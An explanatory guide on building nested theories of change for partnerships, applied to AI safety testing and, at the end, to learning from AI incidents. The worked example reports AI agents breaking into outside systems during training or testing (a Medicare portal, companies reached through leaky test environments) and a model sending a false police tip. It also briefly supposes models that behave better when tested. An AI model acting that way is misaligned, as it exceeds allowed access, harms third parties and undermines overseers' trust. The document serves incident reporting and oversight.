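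Kellett describes theories of change at four levels, from an organisation's general view of how change happens down to a single project. She points out that an organisation working in 80 countries needs a more general theory than one working in a single country. The single-country organisation's theory may look like a large charity's plan for one of its country programmes.

Sometimes it makes sense to divide a theory by question instead of by team. *Theories of Change in Reality* describes Quizrr, a company that sells digital training on workers' rights to businesses with global supply chains. Its three nested theories cover how the training improves working conditions, why customers buy it and keep using it, and how it could spread across the market. Keeping them separate was useful because the company could succeed at any one of these and fail at the others.

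More levels take more time, and agreeing on even one can be slow. Moore, Michie and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a programme theory for a transdisciplinary research collaboration*, describe a four-year project on health and sustainability that involved 13 institutions and six cities. Agreeing on a single theory took 18 versions and two years, half of the project's time. The team called the process "contentious and time-consuming, but ultimately valuable", and said that it had helped them work together and plan their evaluation. A programme on a fast-moving problem such as AI safety would have to start work from a rough version and correct it along the way.

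### What happened in the research hubs

The best evidence on fitting organisations' plans inside a shared one comes from the UK's Global Challenges Research Fund. The government planned to spend £200 million on 12 research hubs, which studied problems such as poor health and environmental damage in developing countries. Together the hubs had up to 400 partner organisations in 85 countries. The fund required each hub to submit a draft theory of change with its proposal and a full one within six months of starting.

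For *Theory of Change in Complex Research for Development Programmes*, Chapman, Boodhoo and colleagues (2023) read documents from all 12 hubs and interviewed 13 people at ten of them. Only one hub had invested in explicit visual system mapping. Its staff found the maps very useful for managing the project, but the hub had to hire an extra person. Many of the others wrote several nested theories or simplified their main one.

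Nesting allowed the main theory to stay fairly stable while teams revised their own, and a researcher in one country could draw a diagram that made sense to people there. But most hubs lacked the staff to do it properly. One manager said that it sounded good in theory but had been a "disaster" in practice because there wasn't enough time or money. Another called the half-finished attempts "a waste of time" and wished the hub had just checked how each team's work contributed to the original theory.

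The reasons were mostly practical. Interviewees at eight of the ten hubs mentioned a lack of capacity. Some managers had not expected to be responsible for evaluation at all, and one had to fit the theory of change into a tenth of their working time. Six months was also a short time for partners who barely knew each other, and one hub spent two years establishing trust.

Hubs found simple, often linear diagrams useful both for results under their direct influence and for wider effects, which depend on other people copying or extending their work. For the wider effects, the diagrams gave everyone the same general direction. In its evaluation guidelines, the fund had expected more elaborate methods to suit these effects. Interviewees at all ten hubs saw some benefit in having a theory of change, and five described it as a common language. Chapman and colleagues conclude that a simple theory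 may be better than a complex one that nobody has time to finish.

This seems right, although the study can't show which hubs achieved more. It relies on the opinions of people who managed the work, and three of its authors had worked for one of the hubs. It also covers only the first two and a half years, before government cuts disrupted the programme.

Dutch partnerships on food and water had similar difficulties. In a survey that van Tulder and Keen cite, 50 per cent of respondents found it helpful to specify a theory of change and 55 per cent found it difficult. For a results chain, which is simpler, the figures were 70 per cent and 34 per cent. However, an evaluation of more than fifty Dutch development partnerships suggested that those with more sophisticated theories were more successful. Van Tulder and Keen note that it was unclear what "sophisticated" meant. Well-run partnerships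 may also be better at writing theories, so the theory may not have caused the success.

A programme with little money could reasonably settle for one simple shared diagram, a page from each organisation and the matrix. The partners can then spend their remaining time on the few hand-offs that would do the most damage if they failed.

### When one level changes

An organisation can change its nested theory without telling anyone, as long as the results that others rely on stay the same. For example, the testing company can replace its classroom training with coaching without informing its partners, but if it can no longer deliver results two weeks before a release, it needs to tell the developers who planned around that date.

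A change to a shared outcome affects every organisation with a P or a U in that row. In the city programme, a decision to offer child care only during day shifts would affect the council, the charity and the employers. To make the affected organisations easier to identify, the partners can give every shared outcome a permanent number, write it beside the last box of each nested theory, and date each version. The coordinating body, which maintains the shared theory, then knows whom to ask about a change.

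Funders can make it harder to revise a theory of change. At one of the research hubs, some staff accepted the theory only after the funder confirmed in writing that they could revise it every year. At another, the theory was not very helpful, but an interviewee was told not to change it much because the funder had already approved it. Van Tulder and Keen warn that both sides will probably be disappointed if a funder holds partners to a theory they produced in an early brainstorming session. For the hardest problems, they expect partners to revise their activities, their understanding of the problem and perhaps the membership of the partnership.

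But a partner that can revise its theory at will can also lower a target after missing it. Van Tulder and Keen recommend recording the reasons for each change and the data behind it. The partners should also keep the old version, so that anyone can see whether the company moved its deadline before or after missing it.

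## Running the programme and finding out whether it works

The coordinating body convenes the partners and tracks their progress. When a partner changes its plan, it only has to tell this body, which works out which other partners need to know and informs them.

### Who coordinates, and who pays for it

Much of the coordinating body's work is clerical. It keeps the current version of the theory, reminds partners of approaching hand-offs, collects the indicators, calls the review meetings and records the decisions. It also has to notice when one partner's result will arrive too late for another to use, and give bad news to organisations that aren't obliged to act on it. It shouldn't run a project of its own within the programme, because it would then be judging organisations it competes with for funding.

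Every candidate to run the programme has a drawback. A funder can get everyone to attend meetings, but grantees rarely tell a funder that their project is failing. A government department can bring rivals together, but developers may say little in front of officials who regulate them. A developer's competitors won't trust it with their release dates. A university centre or a charity is often the most acceptable choice, but it may lack the standing to get responses from the others. One reasonable arrangement is for a small neutral organisation to do the daily work while a steering group of partners and funders takes the decisions.

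In AI safety, the coordinating body may also hear about unreleased systems and unrepaired faults. It can limit this risk by asking partners only whether a result arrived on time, not what the result was. A lawyer should check what rival developers may tell each other about release dates, because competition law restricts such exchanges.

Coordination is hard to pay for because it belongs to no single project. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Assessing Systems Change* (2019) reports a similar problem with evaluation. Participants in a workshop for funders said that evaluation money usually goes to individual grantees and their partners, not to wider collaborations. The safest source of funding for coordination is a multi-year grant from more than one funder. Membership fees are riskier because the developers could pay the most and might expect the most influence in return.

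The budget also needs a ceiling. In the earlier example with four middling conditions, spreading the effort loses its small advantage once more than about 18 per cent of that effort goes to coordination.

### Separate grants or linked projects

A funder can give each organisation its own grant or fund a set of linked projects under one agreement. Separate grants are simple, and one partner's failure doesn't endanger the others' funding. But each organisation then has a reason to deliver what its own agreement lists and treat everything else as optional. A testing company with a target of 50 reports a year will write 50 reports, even if half of them reach developers too late.

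Under linked funding, part of the money depends on a shared result, which should give partners a reason to help each other. A common bonus gives them only a weak incentive. Suppose seven partners will split £70,000 equally if developers repair dangerous faults before release, and one partner could raise the chance of that by 20 percentage points by spending £5,000 on faster reports. This would raise the group's expected bonus by £14,000 but the partner's own share by only £2,000, so the partner has no financial reason to do it.

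Tying the money to particular hand-offs works better. The testing company could receive the last part of its grant when the developer confirms that a usable report arrived by the agreed date. Somebody independent would have to settle disputes, because a developer may be slow to confirm a report it didn't want.

Paying a partner for results it doesn't control can discourage it from changing its plan. *Contribution analysis for adaptive management* (Apgar, Hernandez and Ton, 2020) looks at four large development programmes that tried to adapt as they learned. The contract for one, the Private Enterprise Programme Ethiopia, tied payment to results at every level, including the number of jobs created. This caused tension between the programme's internal and external evaluators over how to count the results. Staff at the Rainforest Alliance, by contrast, said they were lucky to have a donor that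 let them design their own monitoring.

Most programmes could combine the two arrangements. Each partner would get a separate grant for its main work, and a smaller linked grant would cover the important hand-offs and the coordinating body.

### Putting the work in order

A theory of change shows which outcomes depend on which others, but often not how long each one takes or who is responsible for it. Partners need to add a date and an owner to every shared outcome. The owner should be a named person, because a question addressed to a whole organisation can go unanswered for weeks. In the programme to reduce missed faults, the plan might look like this:

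| Task | Who owns it | Months needed | What must come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define a dangerous fault | An official at the standards body | 4 | Nothing |
| Put an access date into contracts | The developer's head of safety | 3 | The definition |
| Hire and train testers | The testing company's director | 5 | Nothing |
| Test one system before release | The testing company's lead tester | 1 | The contracts and the testers |
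| Repair the faults | The developer's head of engineering | 2 | The test |

The longest chain of steps runs through the definition and the contracts and takes ten months. Hiring can therefore run two months late without delaying the first repair, but every week lost on the definition delays the repair by a week. If the standards body issued a rough definition after one month, the plan would take eight months. That saves two months rather than three, because the programme would then be waiting for testers.

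Delays are most likely where several chains meet. If the contracts and the testers each have an independent 0.8 chance of being ready on time, testing has only a 0.64 chance of starting on time. If it depended on five such tasks, the chance would be 0.33.

When two tasks can go in either order, it usually makes sense to start with the one that is cheap and likely to fail. Suppose a testing team costs £400,000 and has a 0.9 chance of working, while negotiating access costs £100,000 and has a 0.3 chance. The programme needs both, so its chance of success is 0.27 in either order. If it builds the team first, it will spend £490,000 on average. If it negotiates first, it will spend £220,000 on average, because it will usually learn that it can't get access and stop there. But if the negotiation succeeds, the programme will then have to wait while it builds the team.

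### Indicators, tests and triggers

Each shared outcome needs an indicator, and the obvious one can be misleading. For example, testers may find fewer faults because the systems are safer or because the testing is worse. To tell the difference, a developer could plant 20 known faults in a copy of its system. If the testers find 16 of them, along with 40 real faults, they are catching about 80 per cent, which suggests there were about 50 real faults and they missed about ten. This estimate assumes the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones, but they are probably easier, so the testers are likely to have missed more than ten.

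The assumptions need tests too, but there are too many to test them all. Devaney (2026), an evaluator, asks teams to complete a sentence for every arrow in their diagram: "We expect A to lead to B because we assume ______." She recommends testing the assumptions that are both very uncertain and very important to the result. The partners should decide in advance what finding would make them revise the theory, because it is easy to explain away a bad result after seeing it.

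| Shared outcome | Indicator | Risky assumption | Test | Revise the theory if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers can run the main tests without help | Share of planted faults they find | Trained testers stay | Count resignations every quarter | More than a quarter leave within a year |
| Developers give access by the agreed date | Days late, for each release | They keep to the date even when a launch is urgent | Check the next three urgent launches | Access is late for two of them |
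| Developers act on the results before release | Share of serious faults they repair in time | A clear report is enough to make them accept a delay | Follow the next five serious faults | They repair fewer than three in time |

Simple probability helps to set the thresholds. Suppose the partners expect developers to repair 80 per cent of serious faults in time. If they are right, there is only about a 6 per cent chance that developers will repair fewer than three out of five serious faults in time, so the trigger in the last row would seldom cause a false alarm. If the true rate is 30 per cent, that chance rises to about 84 per cent.

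A trigger that depends on an event also needs a date, in case the event never happens. If no serious fault turns up within six months, the partners should meet anyway and ask why. The Ethiopian programme reviewed its theories every quarter for each sector and every year overall. Apgar and colleagues report that staff at first found the annual reviews by outsiders intimidating, but that this changed when the programme began holding its own quarterly meetings, which covered much the same questions.

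### Correcting the action or the theory

When a programme misses a target, its staff may need to do the same things better, or they may need to revise their understanding of how the change happens. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how organisations learn, called the first correction single-loop learning and the second double-loop learning. In Devaney's version, single-loop learning means examining the boxes in the diagram, and double-loop learning means examining the arrows.

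*The Essence of Program Theory*, from a handbook by Sue Funnell and Patricia Rogers, shows how to tell which correction is needed. Its example is a programme that gives people an apple a day to improve their health, on the theory that apples provide vitamin C. The middle column below applies the same reasoning to AI testing.

| Apples | AI testing | What to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody delivers the apples | The company sends no reports | The action |
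| People get the apples but don't eat them | Developers get the reports but don't read them | The theory of how to engage people |
| People eat them, but their vitamin C doesn't rise | Engineers read the reports but can't repair the faults | An early link in the theory |
| Vitamin C rises, but health doesn't improve | Engineers repair the faults, but the systems cause as much harm as before | A later link |
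| Health improves, but vitamin C doesn't rise | The systems cause less harm, but engineers repaired none of the reported faults | The theory, although the programme succeeded |

The last row is easy to overlook, because few people investigate a success. If the apples worked by replacing crisps and doughnuts, a funder who switched to vitamin pills would waste the money. In the AI case, developers may have become more careful simply because they knew somebody would test their systems. If so, the programme should spend more on frequent tests and less on better reports.

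Rogers points out in BetterEvaluation's *Does evaluation need to be done differently to support adaptive management?* that different kinds of change need approval from different people. A team can improve how it carries out an activity, and perhaps try a new activity with the same objective. Changing the objective, or the whole understanding of the problem, may need approval from every partner and funder. A review meeting attended only by project staff will therefore tend to produce single-loop corrections, whatever the evidence.

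The experience of the four development programmes fits this. In Uganda, the Rainforest Alliance found that its pilots were producing results in districts but not nationally, so the person in charge there recruited a partner with national influence. In a programme on farming and fishing in wetlands, evidence from one country suggested that technical work on the fish trade was not effective and that staff should turn to governance, but the programme manager there blocked the change. Apgar and colleagues conclude that regular reviews support single-loop learning well, while double-loop learning also needs strong evidence and leaders willing to act on it.

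### Contribution analysis

Sooner or later a funder will ask whether the programme made any difference. Contribution analysis is a method for answering when nobody can run an experiment on the whole programme. Mayne, who devised it, describes six steps in ILAC's *Contribution Analysis* (2008), a short guide written for agricultural researchers. For the AI testing programme they would be:

1. Set the question. "Did we help to get dangerous faults repaired before release?" is a question the method can answer. The partners also decide how sure they need to be, and whether a programme of this size could plausibly have had an effect. Itad's *Tools and Tips* (2021) warns that the method is unsuitable for calculating a return on investment.
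2. Write down the theory of change, its assumptions and the risks to them. List other possible causes, such as a new law or a scandal.
3. Gather the existing evidence on the results, the assumptions and the other causes.
4. Put together the contribution story, an account of what the programme did and what followed, and look for its weakest links.
5. Collect new evidence on those links, for example by interviewing the engineers who decided whether to delay a release.
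6. Revise the story, and go back to step 4 if it is still weak.

Suppose the share of serious faults repaired before release rises from 40 to 70 per cent in two years, and a law with heavy fines takes effect halfway through. If most of the rise came before anyone expected the law, the law is unlikely to be the main cause. If developers that never worked with the programme improved just as much, the programme probably did little. Minutes showing that a release team postponed a launch because the programme had reported a fault would be good evidence that the programme contributed to that fault's repair.

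How far along the chain evaluators must look depends on what researchers already know. For a vaccination programme, Mayne thinks it can be enough to confirm that people received the vaccine, because earlier research has shown what follows. For other programmes, evaluators should check whether people changed their behaviour, and sometimes whether the final results appeared. By contrast with vaccination, nobody has shown that AI developers reliably fix a problem after receiving a report, so the partners should at least find out what the developer did.

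Evaluators also have to choose how much of the programme to analyse at once. The Ethiopian programme had more than 60 interventions. Tracing the causes behind each one in depth would have cost too much, and an analysis of the whole programme would have been too general to act on. The evaluators therefore analysed it sector by sector, which showed differences large enough for a manager to use.

The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group advises evaluators to explain how a change came about before asking what part the programme played. This order is sensible because an evaluator who starts with the programme is likely to overestimate its influence. The group also found that its evaluators had used contribution analysis too little or inconsistently, so a funder should ask evaluators who say they used it what they actually did.

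### Testing one part with a trial

A controlled trial of one component is still possible if there are many cases, somebody can assign them at random and the result appears soon. *Making predictions of programme success more reliable* (Cartwright, Charlton and colleagues, 2020) describes one in North Macedonia, where a programme paid poor families whose children attended school. In half of the households the programme paid the mother, and in the other half it paid the head of the household, usually the father. Mothers tend to spend more of the money on the family, but fathers in that setting had unusually strong control over their children, so the researchers didn't know which would work better. They also compared equal payments through the year with a larger final one.

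A testing company could do something similar with its reports. It would tell developers about every fault, because hiding a dangerous one would be wrong, but would include instructions for reproducing only a random half of them. Detecting a rise in the repair rate from 50 to 70 per cent would take roughly 90 faults in each group, assuming developers deal with each fault separately. This is feasible for a large testing company. But nobody can randomise a treaty, and the partners would learn very little from comparing five developers that signed an agreement with five that didn't.

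### A stricter theory of change

Cartwright and colleagues think that most theories of change leave out what planners need to predict success. They mention programmes that paid parents to take their children to clinics that did not exist. Their alternative, a causal-process-tracing theory of change, sets out every significant step between the action and the result. Most of these steps are things a person or institution does, because a cause usually has to be an activity, not just a state of affairs.

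The planner then explains each arrow in four ways. Take the arrow from "the release team reads the report" to "the release team postpones the launch":

| What the planner adds | Example |
|---|---|
| A principle that explains why one step tends to cause the next | People avoid decisions for which their superiors will blame them |
| Support factors, which must be present | A manager has the authority to postpone, and the directors care about safety |
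| Derailers, which could stop the step | A rival launches first, or the company has already announced the date |
| Safeguards against the derailers | Reports are due before any announcement, and the same rule binds rivals |

The planner also explains why the programme as a whole should work and describes the settings in which it can. The principles are only tendencies. For example, fear of blame pushes a manager towards postponing the launch, but fear of losing customers may outweigh it.

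Cartwright and colleagues suggest writing a general version of the theory first and then replacing its abstract terms with local facts. For a cash programme, the general version might include the condition that families can collect the money cheaply. In North Macedonia, that meant cheques they could cash at local banks and post offices. A general theory for AI testing might require "an official who can order a delay". If the planners can't name that official in a particular country, the programme may not work there.

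The extra detail also helps with evaluation. In a cash programme, slow paperwork is a derailer, because parents who keep getting paid after a child drops out will stop taking the conditions seriously. The programme should therefore measure how many days the paperwork takes. If a result appears even though an essential support factor was missing, something other than the programme probably caused it.

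All this takes a lot of thought and often new research. Cartwright and colleagues use three worked cases to show how to build such a theory, but the cases don't show that planners who have one make better predictions. Most AI safety programmes should probably reserve the method for the two or three arrows whose failure would make the whole plan fail.

### When the field changes within months

Some parts of an AI safety theory of change go out of date much faster than others. For example, an assumption with a 10 per cent chance of becoming false each month has a 73 per cent chance of still being true after three months, but only a 28 per cent chance after a year. A second assumption, with a 1 per cent chance of becoming false each month, has an 89 per cent chance of still being true after a year, so an annual review is enough for it but far too late for the first.

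| Part of the theory | How fast it is likely to age | What should trigger a review |
|---|---|---|
| What AI systems can do, and what tests can detect | Within months | A major release, or a test that every new system passes |
| Release timetables and the list of leading developers | Within months | A missed access date, or a strong system from a newcomer |
| Developers' safety policies and access agreements | Within a year or so | A new version of a policy, or a change of management |
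| Laws and the powers of officials | Usually over years | A new law, a court ruling or an election |
| Developers' reasons to race each other | Slowly | A binding agreement, or a merger |

Most of these events require only a new date or number, but the partners should redraw the diagram when the reason behind an arrow no longer holds. For example, if AI systems started to recognise tests and behave better during them, passing a test would no longer be a good reason to release a system. If developers began releasing a new system every month, a plan that needs four weeks of access before each release would also have to change. Good news can also require a redraw, since a law that compels access would make part of the programme unnecessary.

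Redrawing the theory of change means that every partner that relied on the old version has to check its own plan. To limit this work, the coordinating body could ask two or three people to review each event within a fortnight and decide whether it affects a number, an arrow or the goal. Only a change to an arrow or the goal would need a full meeting. The reviewers should record their decision even when they change nothing, so that others can tell later that they noticed the event.

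### How programmes stop learning

In many programmes, the theory of change diagram helps to win the grant and nobody opens it again. Apgar and colleagues found that people were more likely to remember a theory of change, and to defend or criticise it, if they had helped to write it. Bringing the diagram to the meeting where partners set their budgets also helps to keep it in use. If it hasn't influenced any decisions in a year, the partners should simplify it or stop paying to maintain it.

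Reporting can also take time away from the work. The funders at the 2019 workshop admitted that grantees owe too many different reports to different funders. If seven partners each report every quarter to four funders, they write 112 reports a year. If the funders accepted a common report from each partner, they would write 28. Reports written to satisfy a donor also tend to leave out failures. A member of the Rainforest Alliance team said that under many donors' quarterly targets "you end up checking boxes".

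The hardest problem to prevent is a strand of work that continues after everyone knows it is failing, because nobody can stop it. The coordinating body usually has no power over the partners, each funder controls only its own grant, and the organisation doing the work needs the money to pay its staff. The partners should therefore agree at the start who can end a strand and on what evidence, and the organisation doing the work should not have a vote. The agreement should also guarantee that organisation six months' salaries and a chance to bid for the money it gives up. It may then admit failure sooner, whereas an organisation that would lose its whole grant will ask for one more year.

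## A worked example on learning from AI incidents

In 2026 several AI developers found that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers during training or testing. Some told the people affected within days, while others took months. A planner could say the problem is that a safety incident at one AI developer does not change practice at others in time.

The incidents in this example are real, but the programme built on them was invented for illustration, including its probabilities, deadlines and thresholds. No organisation has agreed to take part in it.

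### The incidents and when people heard about them

On 19 June an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first looked at the email the next afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

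The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach, and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email.

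The second case involves Irregular, an Israeli firm that runs security tests for AI developers. Some of its test environments were connected to the internet when they should not have been, and models from four developers used the connection to enter real companies' systems. Anthropic began to check its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company identified three incidents by 24 July, notified Irregular and the affected companies on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July.

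Irregular told the other developers in late July. The four companies then separately announced what was really one fault, with Google last (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Google had thought an announcement unnecessary because its models had done no damage, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's. On 7 August, six weeks before Google's case came out, Irregular would not say whether any other clients had had the same problem (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

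| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | September |
| Anthropic, Irregular's tests | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Meta, Irregular's tests | Spring | Late July | First week of August |
| Google, Irregular's tests | May | Late July | 18 September |
| Anthropic, false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September | 9 October |

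More encouragingly, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look within two days, and a warning reached Google and Meta soon afterwards, without any law requiring it. But this depended on Anthropic choosing to look and on all of them using the same contractor. It also left a lot undiscovered. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's first review missed a batch of records, and that staff found a fourth case in August only because they were preparing material for METR, an independent AI evaluator. Anthropic's July review covered cybersecurity tests, so it did not catch the model that sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police that month.

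### What has changed since October

The US federal government has moved quickly, mostly without new laws. On 9 October, after Anthropic reported more incidents, officials said that developers must notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. A week later, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions without instruction and those actions compromise its operator's controls. A near-miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The agencies ask companies to report both. Bills in Congress would make incident reporting compulsory, but Tam, in *United States*, notes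 that none has become law.

States and other governments have binding rules, or plans for them:

| Place | Status | Deadline for reporting | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | Which incidents are serious enough |
| New York | In force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours to an authority such as the police if someone may soon die or be badly hurt | Whether other developers will learn anything from the reports |
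| Illinois | In force from the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with independent audits from 2028 | Whether audits will cover how a developer uses other companies' lessons |
| European Union | In force since August 2025 | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Independent investigation and the sharing of lessons |
| Australia | Planned | None yet | Nearly everything |

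The gaps in the California and EU rules are already visible. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from an AI governance think tank, reports that California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation or make developers share what they learn.

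Australia's plans are less definite than some headlines suggested. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare breach. One, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no duty and sets no starting date. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

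New York opened a portal for developers to register on the same day. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains that the 72 hours run from when a company determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that make this reasonable to believe. If this rule had applied to the Medicare breach, the 72 hours would have started by 12 August and the report would have been due by 15 August, 26 days before the email. Under California's 15-day limit, it would have been due 14 days before the email. Neither deadline would have made OpenAI notice the breach sooner. The report would also have gone to officials in New York or California, who would have had to pass it on to Canberra, and the breach may not have been serious enough to require a report in either state.

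### Eight drivers of the problem

A planner would normally collect the drivers from developers, contractors, officials and victims. The public record is enough for a first list.

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that a candid report is valuable to other developers, and also to a plaintiff or prosecutor, because it records what failed and when the company knew. Fear of liability is therefore a plausible reason for companies to hold back reports, but nobody has documented a 2026 report that a company held back because of it. OpenAI said it was waiting for facts, and Google said it had seen no damage. A company is unlikely to admit that it fears a lawsuit, so the partners should ask its former staff and lawyers in private.

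| Driver | What supports it | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers find incidents late | Up to 54 days for the Medicare breach, and about ten weeks for the police tip | Developers |
| They wait for complete facts before telling anyone | Kwon's evidence to the inquiry | Developers, or a law with a deadline |
| They fear liability | Hoefer's argument, without a documented case | Legislators |
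| Legal definitions of a serious incident are narrow or unclear | California's response to the Hugging Face attack, in GovAI's account | Legislators and standards bodies |
| Contractors keep their clients' incidents confidential | Irregular's refusal, which Martin reported | Developers and contractors |
| Developers share contractors | One fault at Irregular affected four of them | Developers |
| Nobody who receives a report can act on it | The unread email to Services Australia | Governments |
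| Nobody has to pass on the lessons | The EU rules, again according to GovAI | Governments and industry bodies |

The first four drivers affect whether a report exists and how soon. Late discovery delays everything after it. Fear of liability makes developers wait longer for complete facts and say less when they do report, and a narrow definition allows them to say nothing. The other drivers affect what happens after a report is made. Confidentiality keeps a warning from reaching other developers. An authority without skilled staff can't work out what went wrong, and one with no duty to share its findings may keep a good analysis to itself.

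Shared contractors need two arrows in a theory of change diagram, because they increase both the number of developers that one fault can affect and the number that one warning can reach. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* describes Irregular as one of the few specialists in its field, with about 35 employees. It would therefore be difficult for every developer to use a different contractor, and doing so would also stop one contractor's warning from reaching several developers.

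The map also has two reinforcing loops. In the harmful one, fear of liability leads to guarded reports, so others learn less about which precautions work. Similar incidents follow, and the lawsuits they bring increase the fear. In the useful one, a developer's disclosure prompts others to search their records, and some find and disclose their own incidents, as Anthropic did. A law that punished whoever disclosed first would strengthen the harmful loop and weaken the useful one.

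### Would a reporting law be enough?

An incident at one developer changes practice at others only if the developer detects it and reports it, somebody works out the cause, and the other developers act on the result. Suppose these four steps now succeed with probabilities of 0.7, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying them, as in the earlier example of a fault repaired before release, gives a 7 per cent chance that all four succeed. All the inputs in this table are invented, including those for the present situation.

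| Situation | Detection | Reporting | Analysis | Changed practice | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7% |
| A reporting law | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 16% |
| The whole programme | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 40% |
| A law with a narrow definition | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9% |
| A law that makes reports less candid | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 9% |
| A law that also requires good records and follow-up | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 26% |
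| A programme that achieves only half its gains beyond the law | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 26% |
| A law alone, if the last two steps already work well | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 40% |

Based on the first three rows, the law more than doubles the chance of success but leaves it low. Even perfect reporting would raise it to only 17.5 per cent. The whole programme has a much higher chance of success.

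The other rows make the choice less obvious. A badly drafted law achieves almost nothing, either because most incidents fall outside it or because lawyers remove everything useful from the reports. A well-drafted law does as well as a programme that achieves only half of what it aimed for, as programmes often do. If developers already act on most of the warnings they get, a law alone matches the 40 per cent that the programme was supposed to deliver.

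The last two probabilities are therefore the ones to investigate first. A planner could ask each large developer what it changed after the Hugging Face disclosure in July, and when. The known evidence is mixed. Anthropic searched its records, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company temporarily paused some training and testing. But it was responding to a famous case, and a dull report about a near-miss at a rival might get much less attention.

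### The shared outcomes

The partners first need to define "in time". In this example it means within 60 days of the incident, for the developers of the most powerful models and for incidents during training or testing. Working backwards from changed practice, they agree on six outcomes:

1. Developers find serious incidents within 14 days.
2. They send a first report to a government institute and to any affected organisation within three more days.
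3. The institute establishes the cause within another ten days.
4. Every developer exposed to the same cause gets a warning within three days of that.
5. Those developers check their own systems and correct the fault within a further 30 days.
6. The next version of a published standard includes the correction.

The first five add up to 60 days. The sixth takes longer, but without it a developer that starts up next year will never hear of the problem.

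Each arrow depends on an assumption. A first report leads to a known cause only if the developer has kept the records. A known cause leads to a warning only if the institute can describe it without revealing secrets. A warning leads to a correction only if someone at the other company has the time and authority to act on it.

This boundary excludes agents built on freely available models, because the programme works through a handful of companies that hold the records, and nobody holds the records for all of these agents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that such agents also urgently need independent incident reporting, since people had already deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026.

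### Four nested theories

The developer's theory of change ends at outcomes 1, 2 and 5. It will search its agents' records every week instead of waiting for a scandal at another company. One named manager will decide within a day whether an event counts as an incident, and staff will send the first report with whatever facts they have. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned this lesson. The developer needs a clear definition of an incident, a monitored address for reports, and some legal protection for reporting promptly. It will not reveal its customers' names or release dates.

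The outside evaluator is a firm like Irregular, which runs tests for several developers. It will confirm before each test that the environment is closed, watch the test, and stop it if something goes wrong. This work contributes to outcome 1. The evaluator needs each developer to state in writing what the model may access, because Anthropic blamed its incidents partly on a misunderstanding about this. The evaluator will not investigate its own mistakes, which is a job for an organisation like METR. Under its current contracts, it also will not tell one client about another's incident.

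An Australian parliamentary committee wants to go further and place independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Outcome 2 would then depend less on developers' willingness to report. But placing the experts would require the companies' consent or a law, so the partners leave this out of the first version.

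The government institute's theory ends at outcome 3. The institute will acknowledge each report within a day, ask for the records, work out the cause and publish a summary once a year. It needs skilled staff and developers who have preserved the evidence. It will not fine anybody, because developers would then tell it less. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop that the US standards agency held in May, warns governments not to assume that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. Services Australia received a report accurate enough to act on, but nobody read it for a day and a half.

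A standards body produces outcome 6. It will collect the causes that the institute has established, find out which corrections worked, and add them to its standard. To do this, it needs the institute's findings and the developers' experience. It will not check whether anyone complies. A real counterpart is NIST, which plans to revise its guidance on responding to incidents and set up a group for exchanging lessons, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

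An insurer could do some of this work through the prices it charges. Hoefer expects insurers to learn from incident records which controls reduce risk. But insurers need data on a fair number of comparable losses before they can set a price, so the standards body is the better partner to start with.

### Filling in the matrix

P again means that an organisation has agreed to produce an outcome, and U that its own plan uses it.

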